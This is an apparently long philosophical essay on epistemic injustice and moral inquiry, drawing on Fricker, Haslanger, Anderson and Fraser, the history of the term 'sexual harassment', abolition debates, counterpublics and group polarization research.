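Fricker's leading example of hermeneutical injustice is a woman whose boss sexually harassed her before there was a name for it. On Fricker's account, she could not fully make sense of the experience even to herself. Critics objected that marginalized groups often have good concepts that other people won't use. Medina calls it a "dangerous fiction" to imagine a time when nobody could see or express what was wrong with slavery, since enslaved people found many ways to do so.

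In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus coined the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for dominant groups' refusal to adopt concepts that marginalized groups have developed. Dotson called the resulting wrong "contributory injustice." Listeners rely on prejudiced concepts when better ones are available, which keeps the people who developed the better ones from contributing to shared knowledge. Medina notes that these listeners often have a rival interpretation ready, such as that a complaint is an overreaction.

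Fricker replies that her account always allowed for concepts that work well inside a group but fail outside it. She places cases on a scale, from people who can't make sense of their experience even to themselves to people who can explain it to almost everyone except the officials they need to convince. Her remaining disagreement with Medina is largely about blame. Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice has no individual perpetrator, although a listener may be at fault for resisting a new idea out of self-interest. Medina puts more of the responsibility on listeners.

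This disagreement affects what a longer inquiry could achieve. People may invent a missing concept if they have more time, but when the concept already exists and listeners refuse to accept it, they may keep refusing for as long as they benefit. Families with live-in housekeepers, for example, have something to lose if people come to recognize "permanent availability" as a wrong.

Even when everyone has a concept, people may fail to apply it. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that distorting concepts can crowd out accurate ones. She distinguishes knowing a concept from applying it correctly, since people who know what fruit is may not realize that an avocado is one. Her main example is Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Miller understood what had happened to her, and everyone understood the accusation.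 But many people pictured a rapist as a monster or a creepy stranger, and Turner fitted the image of a "golden boy". His father's letter to the judge dwelt on his athletic and academic achievements, and a friend wrote that he was not a monster. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

Miller's testimony prevailed in court despite Turner's golden-boy image, and he was convicted. Falbo's evidence mainly concerns his lenient sentence and the people who kept describing him as innocent. Her argument also applies to less obvious cases. She discusses Collins's analysis of the "mammy", the stereotype of a Black servant who loves her white employers' family more than her own. Listeners who hold some version of that image may know what exploitation is and still not see it in a household that calls its housekeeper "one of the family", so adding a word to the forum's vocabulary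 wouldn't be enough to correct them.

### Being counted

Even a report that people believe and understand can be lost when someone sorts it into categories. Fricker mentions Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, an educated, white, middle-class man whom a religious fanatic is stalking. He can explain his situation to nearly anyone, but the police have no box for it on their form. Someone like Joe meets this obstacle occasionally, but people whose groups had little say in designing forms meet it more often.

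Small losses multiply from stage to stage. The following calculation is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A group makes up a share *p* of the participants, and its contributions keep a fraction *w* of their weight, while everyone else's keep all of theirs. The group's effective share of the result is then

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

If the group makes up 10% of participants, and its contributions lose one-fifth of their remaining weight at each of four stages (speaking, being believed, being understood and being counted), they keep *w* = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41 of their original weight. If everyone else's contributions keep their full weight, the group's effective share is 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.9), or about 4.4%. Someone inspecting a single stage would see only a one-fifth loss. Removing the loss at one stage would raise the share only to about 5.4%.

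This multiplication assumes that a loss at one stage doesn't affect loss at the next. If, as Medina thinks, people who are hard to understand also seem less credible, the combined loss may be greater.

If everybody lost a fifth at every stage, the shares would not change, so the difference between groups is what matters. Overrating the better-placed speakers therefore has the same effect as underrating the others. Fricker doesn't normally count excess credibility as testimonial injustice, partly because believing one person usually leaves plenty of trust for another. But a summary has limited room, and a vote has a fixed total. There is also a direct trade-off when accounts conflict, as the philosopher Kate Manne argues about cases of his word against hers.

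### Why numbers don't correct a shared error

A group's effective share matters most when a forum votes or averages opinions, because when people reason together, one convincing report can change everyone's mind. If ten housekeepers make the same complaint and each has an independent 41% chance of being heard, the chance that all ten fail is only about half of one percent, so a large forum would almost certainly hear the complaint. But if they fail because the forum has no category for permanent availability, all ten fail for the same reason, and a thousand more complaints of the same kind would fail too.

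The same distinction applies to averages, which reduce independent errors but not a shared bias *b*. Suppose *n* people estimate how serious a wrong is, and their independent errors have standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely they scatter. The mean squared error of the average, which is the typical size of its error after squaring, is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

With a shared bias of *b* = 0.2 and σ = 1, a forum of a hundred people has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A forum of ten thousand has an error of 0.04 + 0.0001 = 0.0401. Making the forum a hundred times larger therefore removes about a fifth of the error, and no further increase can bring it below 0.04. If the shared bias were half as large, 34 people would have a smaller error than any number of people with the original bias.

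Unequal weights are one source of such a bias. Suppose the 10% of participants who have been permanently on call rate the wrong at 10 out of 10, and everyone else rates it at 2. With equal weights, the average is 2.8. If the smaller group's effective share is only 4.4%, the average is about 2.35, and it stays there however large the forum becomes if the proportions stay the same. But if the smaller group is right, 2.8 is nearly as bad as 2.35. Equal weights give this group only a tenth of the say, so the forum will get the right answer only if the other participants learn from them.

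### Could prejudice fade?

An inquiry that supplies more evidence will tend to correct innocent mistakes first and leave prejudices, which by Fricker's definition resist evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are poor at abstract thought and sees no evidence to the contrary. At university he studies beside very capable women. If he then changes his mind, his mistake was innocent, but if he keeps his belief, he is prejudiced.

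Fricker also expects systematic prejudices to persist, because the images of social groups they rest on tend to last. But she gives no timescale, and she gives examples of improvement, such as words for transgender people's experience moving from their own community into general use. Mike and Trevor Phillips, writing in 1998, found that the open racism of the 1950s had more or less vanished from British public life, though exclusion remained routine. Ten thousand years is far longer than either change has taken. If the loss at each of the four stages fell from a fifth to a tenth, the group's effective share would rise from 4.4% to 6.8%.

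So the reply that prejudice fades is a good one where listeners discount a group but still hear it. It is weaker at the earlier stages, when a forum leaves a question off the agenda or refuses a concept altogether. Those cases resemble the version of Wu's model in which one group ignores the other's results, where the gap could become permanent. The forum might also settle a question while the relevant prejudice is still strong, and its fading would then come too late unless someone reopened the question.

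### Better listeners or better rules

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is a virtue. A listener who has it notices when prejudice may have lowered her trust in someone and corrects for it. In *There's No Justice*, Sherman (2016) denies that pursuing this virtue is the solution. One difficulty is that a listener who asks herself whether she is being fair has to rely on the judgment she is trying to check, and she may correct too little or too much. However fair she is, she can't give proper weight to someone the organizers never invited.

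The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks to institutions because she thinks individual virtue can't deal with three sources of unequal credibility, which Christman (2012) lists in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*. People have unequal access to the markers of credibility, such as a good education. They favour their own group, often without malice. They also show a "shared reality bias", a tendency to converge on the outlook of the people they spend time with. Such habits can be harmless in one person and still do damage across a segregated society, where they form a pattern. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* reports that Anderson's remedy is integration. Saray Ayala-López, whose work is discussed in Madva's *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, similarly blames many testimonial injustices on people following unfair norms. A forum that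 trusted only speakers who cite documents would have such a norm.

Christman replies that rules need support from the people who live under them. He argues that many white people in the United States resented affirmative action because they didn't share its purpose, and that it worked less well as a result. Participants in a worldwide forum could similarly sabotage a rule about whom to hear by attending the required sessions without giving them any thought. Fricker's position is close to Anderson's. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* she argues that juries, police forces and complaints panels also need the virtue of testimonial justice, and in 2016 she called for policies that would give people a more equal part in shaping shared concepts.

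The two remedies, rules and the efforts of individual listeners, work best at different stages. Rules can determine who sets the agenda, who is invited and how a summary records dissent. They can't make anyone believe a speaker or try to understand her, so belief and understanding depend in large part on individual listeners.

### When low credibility is deserved

Some speakers are careless, mistaken or dishonest, and a forum that believed everyone equally would learn less than one that distinguished reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Fricker likewise thinks a hearer should match her trust to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (Lackey 2018) discusses this requirement as the "evidentialist norm" of credibility. The norm rules out automatically giving marginalized speakers either less credibility or more. It also means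 that a group's share of the population is only a rough guide to the weight it should have. The housekeepers, for example, deserve more than a tenth of the say on what being on call does to a person, and perhaps less than a tenth on tax law.

Oppression complicates the norm because it can make low trust accurate. When a society denies people schooling, listeners have reason to doubt what they say about law or medicine. Listeners go wrong when they extend that doubt to subjects these people know well, which they can do without prejudice. Fricker describes an ethicist who gives too little weight to a colleague's opinion because a website misled her into thinking he is a medical doctor rather than a fellow ethicist. Fricker calls this bad luck, not injustice. But the argument about centralized inquiry is about lost knowledge, so innocent mistakes also count if they repeatedly affect the same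 people.

The hardest cases are claims that no agreed concept yet covers. Christman's example is people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels foreign to them, and who say that doctors have failed to understand them. They may have a genuine need that existing concepts obscure, or an unusual preference that creates no duty for anyone else. Christman doesn't know which, and he argues that a general resolve to listen well can't settle it. A forum would repeat past injustices if it dismissed every such claim, but accepting them all would sometimes mean recognizing duties that nobody has. It would have to consider the arguments for a claim before it could tell whether it had failed to understand the people making it.

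## Where do new moral concepts come from?

"Sexual harassment" is among the best-documented cases of people supplying a missing concept. Hardly anyone used the phrase in 1974, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that sexual harassment was a form of sex discrimination. Women did much of the early work by comparing their experiences in a setting designed for that purpose.

### How consciousness-raising worked

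In the late 1960s, small groups of women in American cities began meeting, often in someone's home, to discuss one subject at a time, such as housework, abortion or pay. Each woman spoke in turn from her own life, and then the group looked for what their stories had in common. If every woman's husband refused to wash dishes, the explanation probably lay outside any single marriage. The philosopher Sally Haslanger notes in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (2020) that Kathie Sarachild, who helped develop the practice, insisted that it was defined by its results rather than by an exact procedure.

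Haslanger describes the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974 because neither the civil rights movement nor the women's movement had given them adequate terms for their lives. They found that other people had considered each of them ugly for being clever, and they called this "smart-ugly". Until then, each woman could have taken the insult as a judgment on her looks.

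### The women at Cornell

In the autumn of 1974 the journalist Lin Farley taught a course on women and work at Cornell University. According to *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker 2005), a documentary history, she found little to assign, so she asked her students to talk about their jobs. Each of them had quit or lost a job at least once because men's behaviour had made her too uncomfortable.

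Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, resigned as an administrative assistant to a Cornell professor after the stress of fending off his advances made her ill. New York State refused her unemployment benefits, and she went to Farley's programme for help. Farley and her colleagues Meyer and Sauvigné took up her case in a press release of 3 April 1975, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*. They reported that the state's unemployment service considered her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". Wood replied that pinching, leering and propositions were as intolerable at work as poor lighting or bad ventilation. The release contains the phrase "sexual harassment" only once, alongside "sexual exploitation" and "sexual intimidation", so the organizers don't seem to have settled on a name yet.

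Fricker made Wood's case her leading example of hermeneutical injustice, although Wood had understood enough to resign and claim benefits before she had the phrase "sexual harassment." She lost her appeal over the benefits.

On 4 May, 275 women attended a "speak-out" in Ithaca, and about twenty of them testified. Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), a transcript of the event, records that the organizers admitted no press and recognized no experts. Nobody was to debate or challenge a speaker, and listeners kept their own stories for an open microphone afterwards. Connie Korbel, a friend of Wood's, testified first. She said she couldn't recall ever having a job without harassment, but had realized this only while listening to Farley's opening remarks.

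Korbel then described a weekend job waiting tables. The owner made passes at her at closing time, and later held back her wages so that she had to stay late to collect them. Friendly bartenders would give her a way out by pretending that a car wouldn't start. She developed headaches and felt sick before work. Yet in the first weeks she had told herself that you "can't blame a guy for trying".

Farley also testified to New York City's Commission on Human Rights. Its head, Eleanor Holmes Norton, wanted the city's affirmative action programmes to cover sexual harassment, but she needed statistics, and nobody had collected any. So the organizers gave a questionnaire to women at the speak-out and to members of a public employees' association who were unfamiliar with the issue. In August, Nemy reported the results in *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, an article in the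 *New York Times*. More than 70% of the 185 respondents had experienced some form of harassment. About a third had tried ignoring it, and in three-quarters of those cases it continued or got worse. More than half of the women who complained through official channels found that nothing happened. Since some respondents had chosen to attend a meeting about harassment, the 70% isn't a reliable estimate for working women in general.

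Later accounts disagree about several details. Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment* says people usually credit Farley with the term and trace it to the 1974 discussions. Baker credits Farley, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné jointly, and says they coined it while preparing publicity for the speak-out. Blakemore says they first considered "coercion" and "intimidation". Some evidence suggests that people elsewhere were using the phrase in the early 1970s. CapRadio says Farley coined it at the New York hearing in April 1975, which is unlikely because the press release of 3 April already contains it. Blakemore dates that hearing to August, but Farley spoke of it on 4 May as something she had already done, which fits the April date in WUWM's *The Woman Who Popularized The Term 'Sexual Harassment'* (2017). Time says Cornell refused Wood benefits, while the press release says the state did.

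### What the phrase added, and how it reached the law

Neither "flirting" nor "leaving for personal reasons" describes what happened to Korbel or Wood, because flirting is mutual and a woman who leaves her job for personal reasons leaves because of something about herself. In her 1978 book, Farley defined sexual harassment as male behaviour that a woman has neither invited nor returned, and that puts her sex role ahead of her function as a worker. The first half of this definition separates harassment from flirting, and the second makes it a working condition, like Wood's bad lighting, and so something an employer should deal with.

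The phrase also grouped leering, pinching, propositions and threats together, so that people could count them, and it gave women a reason to talk to one another. Susan Madar, one of the women Nemy interviewed, said that a woman the men ignored might resent a colleague they pinched, thinking the colleague was playing along. She wouldn't learn that the colleague resented the pinching too, because nobody discussed it.

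Some women had gone to court before the phrase "sexual harassment" was in circulation. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts considered whether firing a woman for refusing her boss's advances was sex discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Five ruled that it wasn't. Those judges regarded such advances as isolated, personal problems unrelated to a woman's sex or her employment.

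Three of the six plaintiffs were Black women, and two of them, Paulette Barnes and Diane Williams, worked for agencies that dealt with race discrimination. Baker argues that their familiarity with that field helped them see the advances as discrimination, and that they drew on earlier rulings about racial harassment at work. Williams won in April 1976. Appeals courts then began reversing the other decisions, starting with Barnes's in July 1977. In 1980 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by then led by Norton, issued guidelines against harassment. The Supreme Court followed in 1986, in a case brought by Mechelle Vinson, a Black bank employee.

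By then the concept covered both a boss who demands sex in return for a job or promotion and a "hostile environment", in which supervisors or co-workers make a workplace intimidating or abusive. Women in construction and coal mining had pressed for the second, because many of their male colleagues wanted to drive them out. In one case, co-workers stripped a miner and covered her in grease. The students and office workers in Ithaca had started from different experiences, and a concept based only on those might have left out the miner's.

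### Why ordinary reflection can leave things as they are

Many philosophers think people should test their moral views by reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Haslanger objects to a narrow version of this method, which balances moral judgments and principles against supposedly uncontroversial facts. She thinks it favours the status quo, because an unjust society can supply both the judgments and the facts. She does not object to the broadest version, in which any belief is open to revision.

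She uses "ideology" for a set of shared meanings that help to sustain injustice by hiding or distorting it. People absorb these meanings by taking part in ordinary practices, often before they can think critically about them. The five district courts show how this could work. Their judges could accept that employers must not discriminate by sex, take it as a fact that a supervisor's advances were a private affair, and conclude that the law didn't apply. These beliefs were consistent, so reasoning from them more carefully wouldn't have exposed the error, which was in how they described the facts.

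Haslanger adds that including a wider range of people isn't enough if the inquiry takes what they say at face value. Korbel could have described her boss's behaviour accurately for years while still thinking of it as part of a game. On Haslanger's account, consciousness-raising can bring about a "paradigm shift", in which people notice different facts and interpret familiar ones differently. But such a shift can also lead people into error, so she describes a process that can make the resulting claim warranted. Its steps need not come in a fixed order:

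1. Someone refuses to accept a practice, perhaps without being able to say why.
2. She compares her reaction with those of others in the same position, to find out whether the problem is hers alone, the work of one bad actor, or something that happens to people in that position generally. The group guards against prejudice and power imbalances in its own discussion.
3. The group tries out new words, interpretations and ways of living, and forms a hypothesis about what causes the problem.
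4. It tests the hypothesis against the best available evidence, including social science, and revises it where necessary.
5. It makes a moral claim, for example that the practice is unjust.

The resulting claim is *pro tanto*, meaning it is a real reason for change, but other reasons may outweigh it. Haslanger doesn't require it to persuade everyone, since people can reject a complaint even when it is justified.

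The women in Ithaca went through most of this. However, the speak-out itself tested very little, because of the rule against challenging speakers. It helped women say things they had never told anyone, and the testing began afterwards, with the questionnaire. Their shared stories also showed a pattern more clearly than its cause. Farley blamed men's need to control women's labour. Freada Klein of the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a Massachusetts group, criticized her for leaving out class and race. Both had listened to many women's accounts, but the accounts hadn't settled the question.

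### Groups that share a false belief

Haslanger raises an obvious objection herself. Parents who believe that vaccines harmed their children also meet, compare experiences and find a pattern that the authorities dismiss. They may be entirely honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million children receive a vaccine, and that in any given week one child in 10,000 shows the first signs of a certain illness, whether vaccinated or not. In the week after the injection, about

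1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

families will see those signs by coincidence. If these families find one another, everyone in the group will have the same true story. They could learn that nothing unusual had happened only by comparing their children with unvaccinated ones, or that week with other weeks, and no amount of sharing within the group will supply the comparison.

Haslanger's fourth step, testing the hypothesis, rules out the parents' claim. It also helps to explain why the women in Ithaca had a stronger case. Korbel saw her employer make the passes and withhold her pay, so she didn't have to infer a hidden cause from a coincidence in time. A group's testimony is good evidence of what its members have witnessed, but much weaker evidence of causes that none of them could observe.

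Neo-Nazis are a harder case because they too have meetings, grievances and a vocabulary of their own. Haslanger replies that their demands rest on false claims about Jews and other minorities, and that nobody has to honour such demands, even if their supporters never admit that the evidence is against them. She concedes, though, that some misguided groups may make claims that evidence can't refute, because the disagreement is purely moral. Her second step gives some further protection, since a group that refuses to hear the people it blames has done little to reduce its own bias. But someone still has to judge which evidence and rules of inquiry are sound. Haslanger calls her argument "seriously incomplete" until she can offer criteria of objectivity.

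So a forum can't recognize a warranted complaint just by checking that the people making it have been through consciousness-raising. It has to examine the complaint, and it can't treat a lack of evidence as a refutation, because in the spring of 1975 the women had no statistics either. Norton took the complaint seriously and asked for data, which would have been about as good a response to a false claim as to a true one.

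### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

People had a word for slavery, and many had arguments against it, long before they abolished it. Elizabeth Anderson has studied what changed minds. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she describes moral principles as rules that everyone could accept together. Whether people can accept a rule is partly an empirical question, which philosophers thinking alone are badly placed to answer.

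One of Anderson's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. He thought women should have equal rights immediately, but he wanted enslaved people to wait for freedom, in many cases for decades. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* summarizes Anderson's account of his reasons. Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that former masters could teach them to use their freedom responsibly. He was right that slavery violated human rights, but these imaginary facts kept him from applying that principle.

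In the United States, abstract principles such as the Golden Rule settled little in the debate over slavery, because abolitionists and slaveholders disagreed about how to apply them. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists either, since many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racist and biblical premises. Slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were better off than workers in the North. Anderson thinks the strongest evidence against this was that people kept escaping north, while no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. She counts the abolitionists' petitions and sugar boycotts as contributions to moral inquiry. She also counts escapes, broken tools and written testimony, because they showed that enslaved people did not accept slavery.

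Enslaved and formerly enslaved people also changed what others thought the issue was. Many white abolitionists saw the wrong of slavery mainly as cruelty and thought they owed its victims sympathy and protection, while Black abolitionists demanded equal political and legal rights. After emancipation, many freed people chose to grow food for their families and refused to work long hours for someone else. White observers called this laziness, though they valued self-employment among white people. In the abstract of her lecture *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes these disputes over the terms of work as critical in shaping how people understood freedom.

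Anderson's general conclusion is that power biases moral judgment and that argument alone seldom corrects the bias. Powerful people begin to listen when they can no longer routinely enforce their wishes, so change requires mass resistance that includes the oppressed. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) argues that a change is more likely to be an improvement if it came about through a process that reduces bias or involves trying out new ways of living. She can therefore call abolition progress without simply assuming that present-day views are right.

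### How much the abolition case proves

Some readers object that so few cases can't support such a strong conclusion. Countries have passed laws to protect children and animals, for example, though neither group ever organized mass resistance.

Tam raises a different difficulty. Anderson treats the British campaign against the slave trade, which Britain outlawed in 1807, as a case of moral learning through protest, but most of the people who signed the petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano made important contributions, but they were a small minority in the movement. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. Defenders of the trade in Parliament largely avoided the moral question and talked about the economy. On Tam's account, a shared expectation that Britons would put up with the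 trade held people back, and the campaigners overcame it by making the trade a matter of national honour.

If Tam is right about Britain, the difficulty there was getting people to act on what they knew, so the case is weaker evidence that an inquiry might fail to notice something. Condorcet and the white abolitionists who offered pity are better evidence for the objection to centralized inquiry, because they were mistaken about what enslaved people were like and what was owed to them.

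The British case also suggests that moral argument had some effect, since defenders of the trade preferred not to answer it. *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), by the political scientist Neta Crawford, argues more broadly that ethical arguments helped to end slavery and colonial rule, partly by making practices that people had regarded as normal seem to need justification. The timing also depended on other things. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, traces the start of the British campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution. This evidence supports a more modest version of Anderson's conclusion, that pressure from below is especially useful where powerful people gain by not listening, but it doesn't show that argument is useless without such pressure.

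### Could an official forum have done this itself?

Official bodies dealt with sexual harassment before and after it had a name. The unemployment service used a standard phrase for Wood's resignation that misdescribed it, and five district courts heard detailed complaints and dismissed them. But the New York commission took up the idea within weeks. Working Women United's newsletter reported in *Issue Draws National Support* that Norton was changing the guidelines she enforced because of an Ithaca woman's testimony. However, the commission was already holding hearings on women at work, and Farley brought a description of the problem that other women had helped her work out.

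A hearing probably could not have replaced those earlier conversations. Witnesses at a hearing speak in public, and officials or opponents may question them. The Ithaca organizers kept out the press and forbade challenges because they were asking women to reveal things that could ruin their reputations. Farley reported that men at local plants had torn down the posters. Many of the women also didn't know they had a complaint until they heard someone else's, so an official who invited complaints from them might have received none.

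Institutions also helped to develop the concept. After student protests, Cornell set up the programme in which Farley taught. Williams and the other plaintiffs adapted a legal concept that courts had already developed for race. After lawsuits by women in construction, the Department of Labor held hearings that led in 1977 to the first federal regulations against harassment at work. Institutions were fairly good at extending the concept, testing it and giving it force, but they could also weaken people's understanding of it. Farley told WNYC Studios that nearly every major American corporation had shown its staff a training film on the subject, and that people no longer really grasp what the phrase means.

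The issue took twelve years to get from Farley's class to the Supreme Court, which is very little time in an inquiry that lasts for centuries. The delay before the class was much longer. Time notes that sexual coercion was already common among domestic workers in the North in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Those women had the experience but worked in separate households, with few chances to compare it. The housekeeper who is always on call is in the same position. She would have to meet other housekeepers to find out that her complaint is about more than her own employers, and she can't because she has no free evenings.

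## Is one public forum better than many?

The women in Ithaca compared their experiences at a meeting closed to the press. Political theorists disagree about whether separate meetings like this only make up for the faults of existing public forums, or whether even a very good forum would need them. The debate starts from an account of public discussion that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas published in 1962.

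### Habermas's ideal

Habermas used "public sphere" to mean the space in which citizens discuss their common affairs, apart from both the state and the market. In his history of it, as the political philosopher Nancy Fraser retells it in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), private people in early modern Europe began meeting to discuss public matters and to demand that governments answer to them. They first wanted information about what the state was doing, and later free speech, a free press and parliaments. Ideally, anyone could join the discussion, and everyone would set rank and private interests aside and argue as equals until they agreed on the common good. *Nations, Publics, and Political Cultures*, by the historian Geoff Eley, opens by defining the public sphere as open to all citizens, with guaranteed access.

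Habermas knew that no real public had lived up to this ideal. He thought the public sphere declined once competing interest groups entered it and public relations replaced scrutiny of the state. But the ideal is close to the long reflection, in which everyone joins one conversation that ends in a considered view of what is best.

Fraser thinks social critics need some idea of a public sphere, but she objects to four assumptions in this version of it: that people who are socially unequal can debate as equals, that one public is better than several, that discussion should keep to the common good, and that the public must stay separate from the state.

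### Fraser's case for many publics

A forum that sets status aside asks people to talk as if they were equals, but the inequalities remain and affect the discussion through manners and style. Fraser draws on historians who found that the clubs and societies where the public sphere grew up also helped set a rising group of middle-class men apart. In revolutionary France, republicans cultivated an austere way of speaking that they considered rational and manly, and they looked down on the salons, where women had more influence. Someone who spoke differently could seem less reasonable, even if no rule kept her out. Fraser also cites research on modern mixed-sex meetings, which found that men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, speak more often and for longer, and get more responses.

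Pretending that such inequalities don't exist usually helps the people who benefit from them, because nobody can raise them as a problem. Fraser wants participants to discuss them openly. She also thinks people can't take part as equals until society itself is roughly equal.

Fraser's case for many publics follows from this. With only one public, members of subordinated groups have nowhere to discuss their needs except in front of the people who dominate them. They are then less likely to find words for what they want, or to notice when talk of what "we" need leaves them out. Separate arenas, which she calls "subaltern counterpublics", reduce this disadvantage without removing it. Her main example is the American feminist movement, with its journals, bookstores, film networks, research centres and festivals. Besides "sexual harassment", she credits it with terms such as "the double shift"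 and "date rape".

Members of a counterpublic withdraw from the wider public to regroup, and they prepare to agitate for change in that public. Fraser thinks a counterpublic's power to liberate people comes from combining these two functions. For example, most people used to regard domestic violence as a private matter affecting a fairly small number of couples. Feminists developed the view that it was widespread and systemic, and argued for that view in public until other people accepted domestic violence as a common concern. Fraser concludes that no forum should rule a topic out as private beforehand, since whether it is private may be the point in dispute.

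She believes that even a society without class, gender or racial hierarchy would need several publics. People would still have different cultural styles, and no forum can suit every style equally well, so a single forum would make some people adopt other people's manners to take part. This is a weaker argument against centralized inquiry. Having to speak in someone else's style may be unfair, but the forum loses knowledge only if the speaker can't restate her point in that style.

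Fraser says her egalitarian society would still need at least one common arena where people from different publics discuss policies that affect them all. She thinks it is an empirical question whether they would share enough ways of arguing to reach agreement there.

### Whether the subaltern can speak

The word "subaltern" originally meant a junior army officer. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used it for groups under the power of a ruling class, and historians of colonial India later adopted it. Fraser took it from Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, a literary theorist whose essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" was published in 1988.

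Spivak's answer was no, although she didn't mean that such people are literally silent. One of her examples is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and could not face an assassination she had agreed to carry out. She expected people to assume she was pregnant by a lover, so she waited until she was menstruating. Her relatives blamed a love affair anyway. Spivak also discusses the colonial debate over the burning of Hindu widows. British officials said they were rescuing the women, and defenders of the practice said the women had wanted to die, but she found no testimony from the widows themselves.

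Fraser's counterpublics need literate people with free time and some money for printing and meeting rooms. By Spivak's stricter standard, a group with all this is hardly subaltern any more. Having many publics therefore helps disadvantaged people most when they can already organize. It does little for the housekeeper with no free evenings, unless someone first frees up time for her.

### The case for a common forum

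Some problems need one decision. Neighbouring countries can't each choose their own climate, and if settlers take a civilization's values to other stars, the people who stay behind will also have to live with the results. People affected by a decision have a claim to some say in it, which they can't exercise if every group deliberates alone. A common forum also exposes each group's claims to people who don't share its assumptions. For example, the parents who blamed vaccines for their children's illnesses needed to hear about children outside their group.

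Separate groups can also become more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) reports that groups in experiments tend to come out of a discussion with a stronger version of the view that most members already leaned towards. One of his two main explanations is social pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people who were asked to match a line to one of the same length made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 36.8% of the time when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer.

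The second is that such a group has a lopsided supply of arguments. Suppose six people each know three arguments for a proposal and one against it, and no two know the same ones. Once they have shared everything, each has heard eighteen arguments for and six against, so the margin has grown from two to twelve. Anyone who judges by the margin will become much more confident, though nobody has lied or given in to pressure. That confidence may be justified if the twenty-four arguments are a fair sample of all there are, but not if there are thirty more against the proposal that nobody in the room had any reason to know.

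In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in groups drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions anonymously. Differences within the groups shrank, and the gap between the two cities grew.

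Consciousness-raising groups are open to doubt because their members' growing agreement could come from insight or from polarization, and might feel much the same to them either way. Fraser concedes that some counterpublics are anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian, and that even well-meaning ones exclude people informally. She still thinks it is good for more assumptions to be challenged in unequal societies. But this benefit depends on groups meeting their opponents, because a group that only withdraws can become more committed to its errors without challenging anyone else's.

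### What disadvantaged people do when they deliberate alone

The Colorado groups consisted of like-minded people, but disadvantaged people often disagree with one another. In *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (2009), Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond distinguish three kinds of "enclave", or separate group, according to whether members share an opinion, a position in relation to the issue, or a sense of identity. A meeting of live-in housekeepers would share a position, but some might be fond of their employers and think the arrangement fair.

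Karpowitz and colleagues studied an enclave of this second kind. In 2006, more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley were planning a wireless broadband network, and organizers at Santa Clara University convened a panel of 12 people to advise on it. Each belonged to at least one group that seldom had broadband at home, such as people on low incomes, disabled people or the elderly. They received a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts at a public hearing, and deliberated with a facilitator over three weekends. A control group of 15 people answered surveys but didn't deliberate.

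The panel learned a good deal. Before the event, none of its members could correctly rank the United States among developed countries for broadband subscriptions. A month afterwards, three-quarters could, while the control group hardly changed. Members also became somewhat more trusting of other people and less likely to think that most people are too selfish to agree on the common good. Most of their other civic attitudes stayed the same.

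The panelists also noticed more disagreement as time went on, the opposite of what we would expect if the group were polarizing. After the first weekend, many couldn't name anything they disagreed about, but by the end all 12 could. One of their longest arguments was about free service for poor households. A committed minority thought it essential, while others feared that people wouldn't value a free service and that its quality would be worse. The panel finally recommended a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. It also raised users' privacy and the public's part in planning the network, two subjects the organizers had left out of the briefing.

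These results show that an enclave of disadvantaged people can avoid polarization, but the study had no mixed group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the enclave did better than a mixed group would have. Seven of the 12 members had college degrees, and the issue was new enough that few people had fixed opinions on it.

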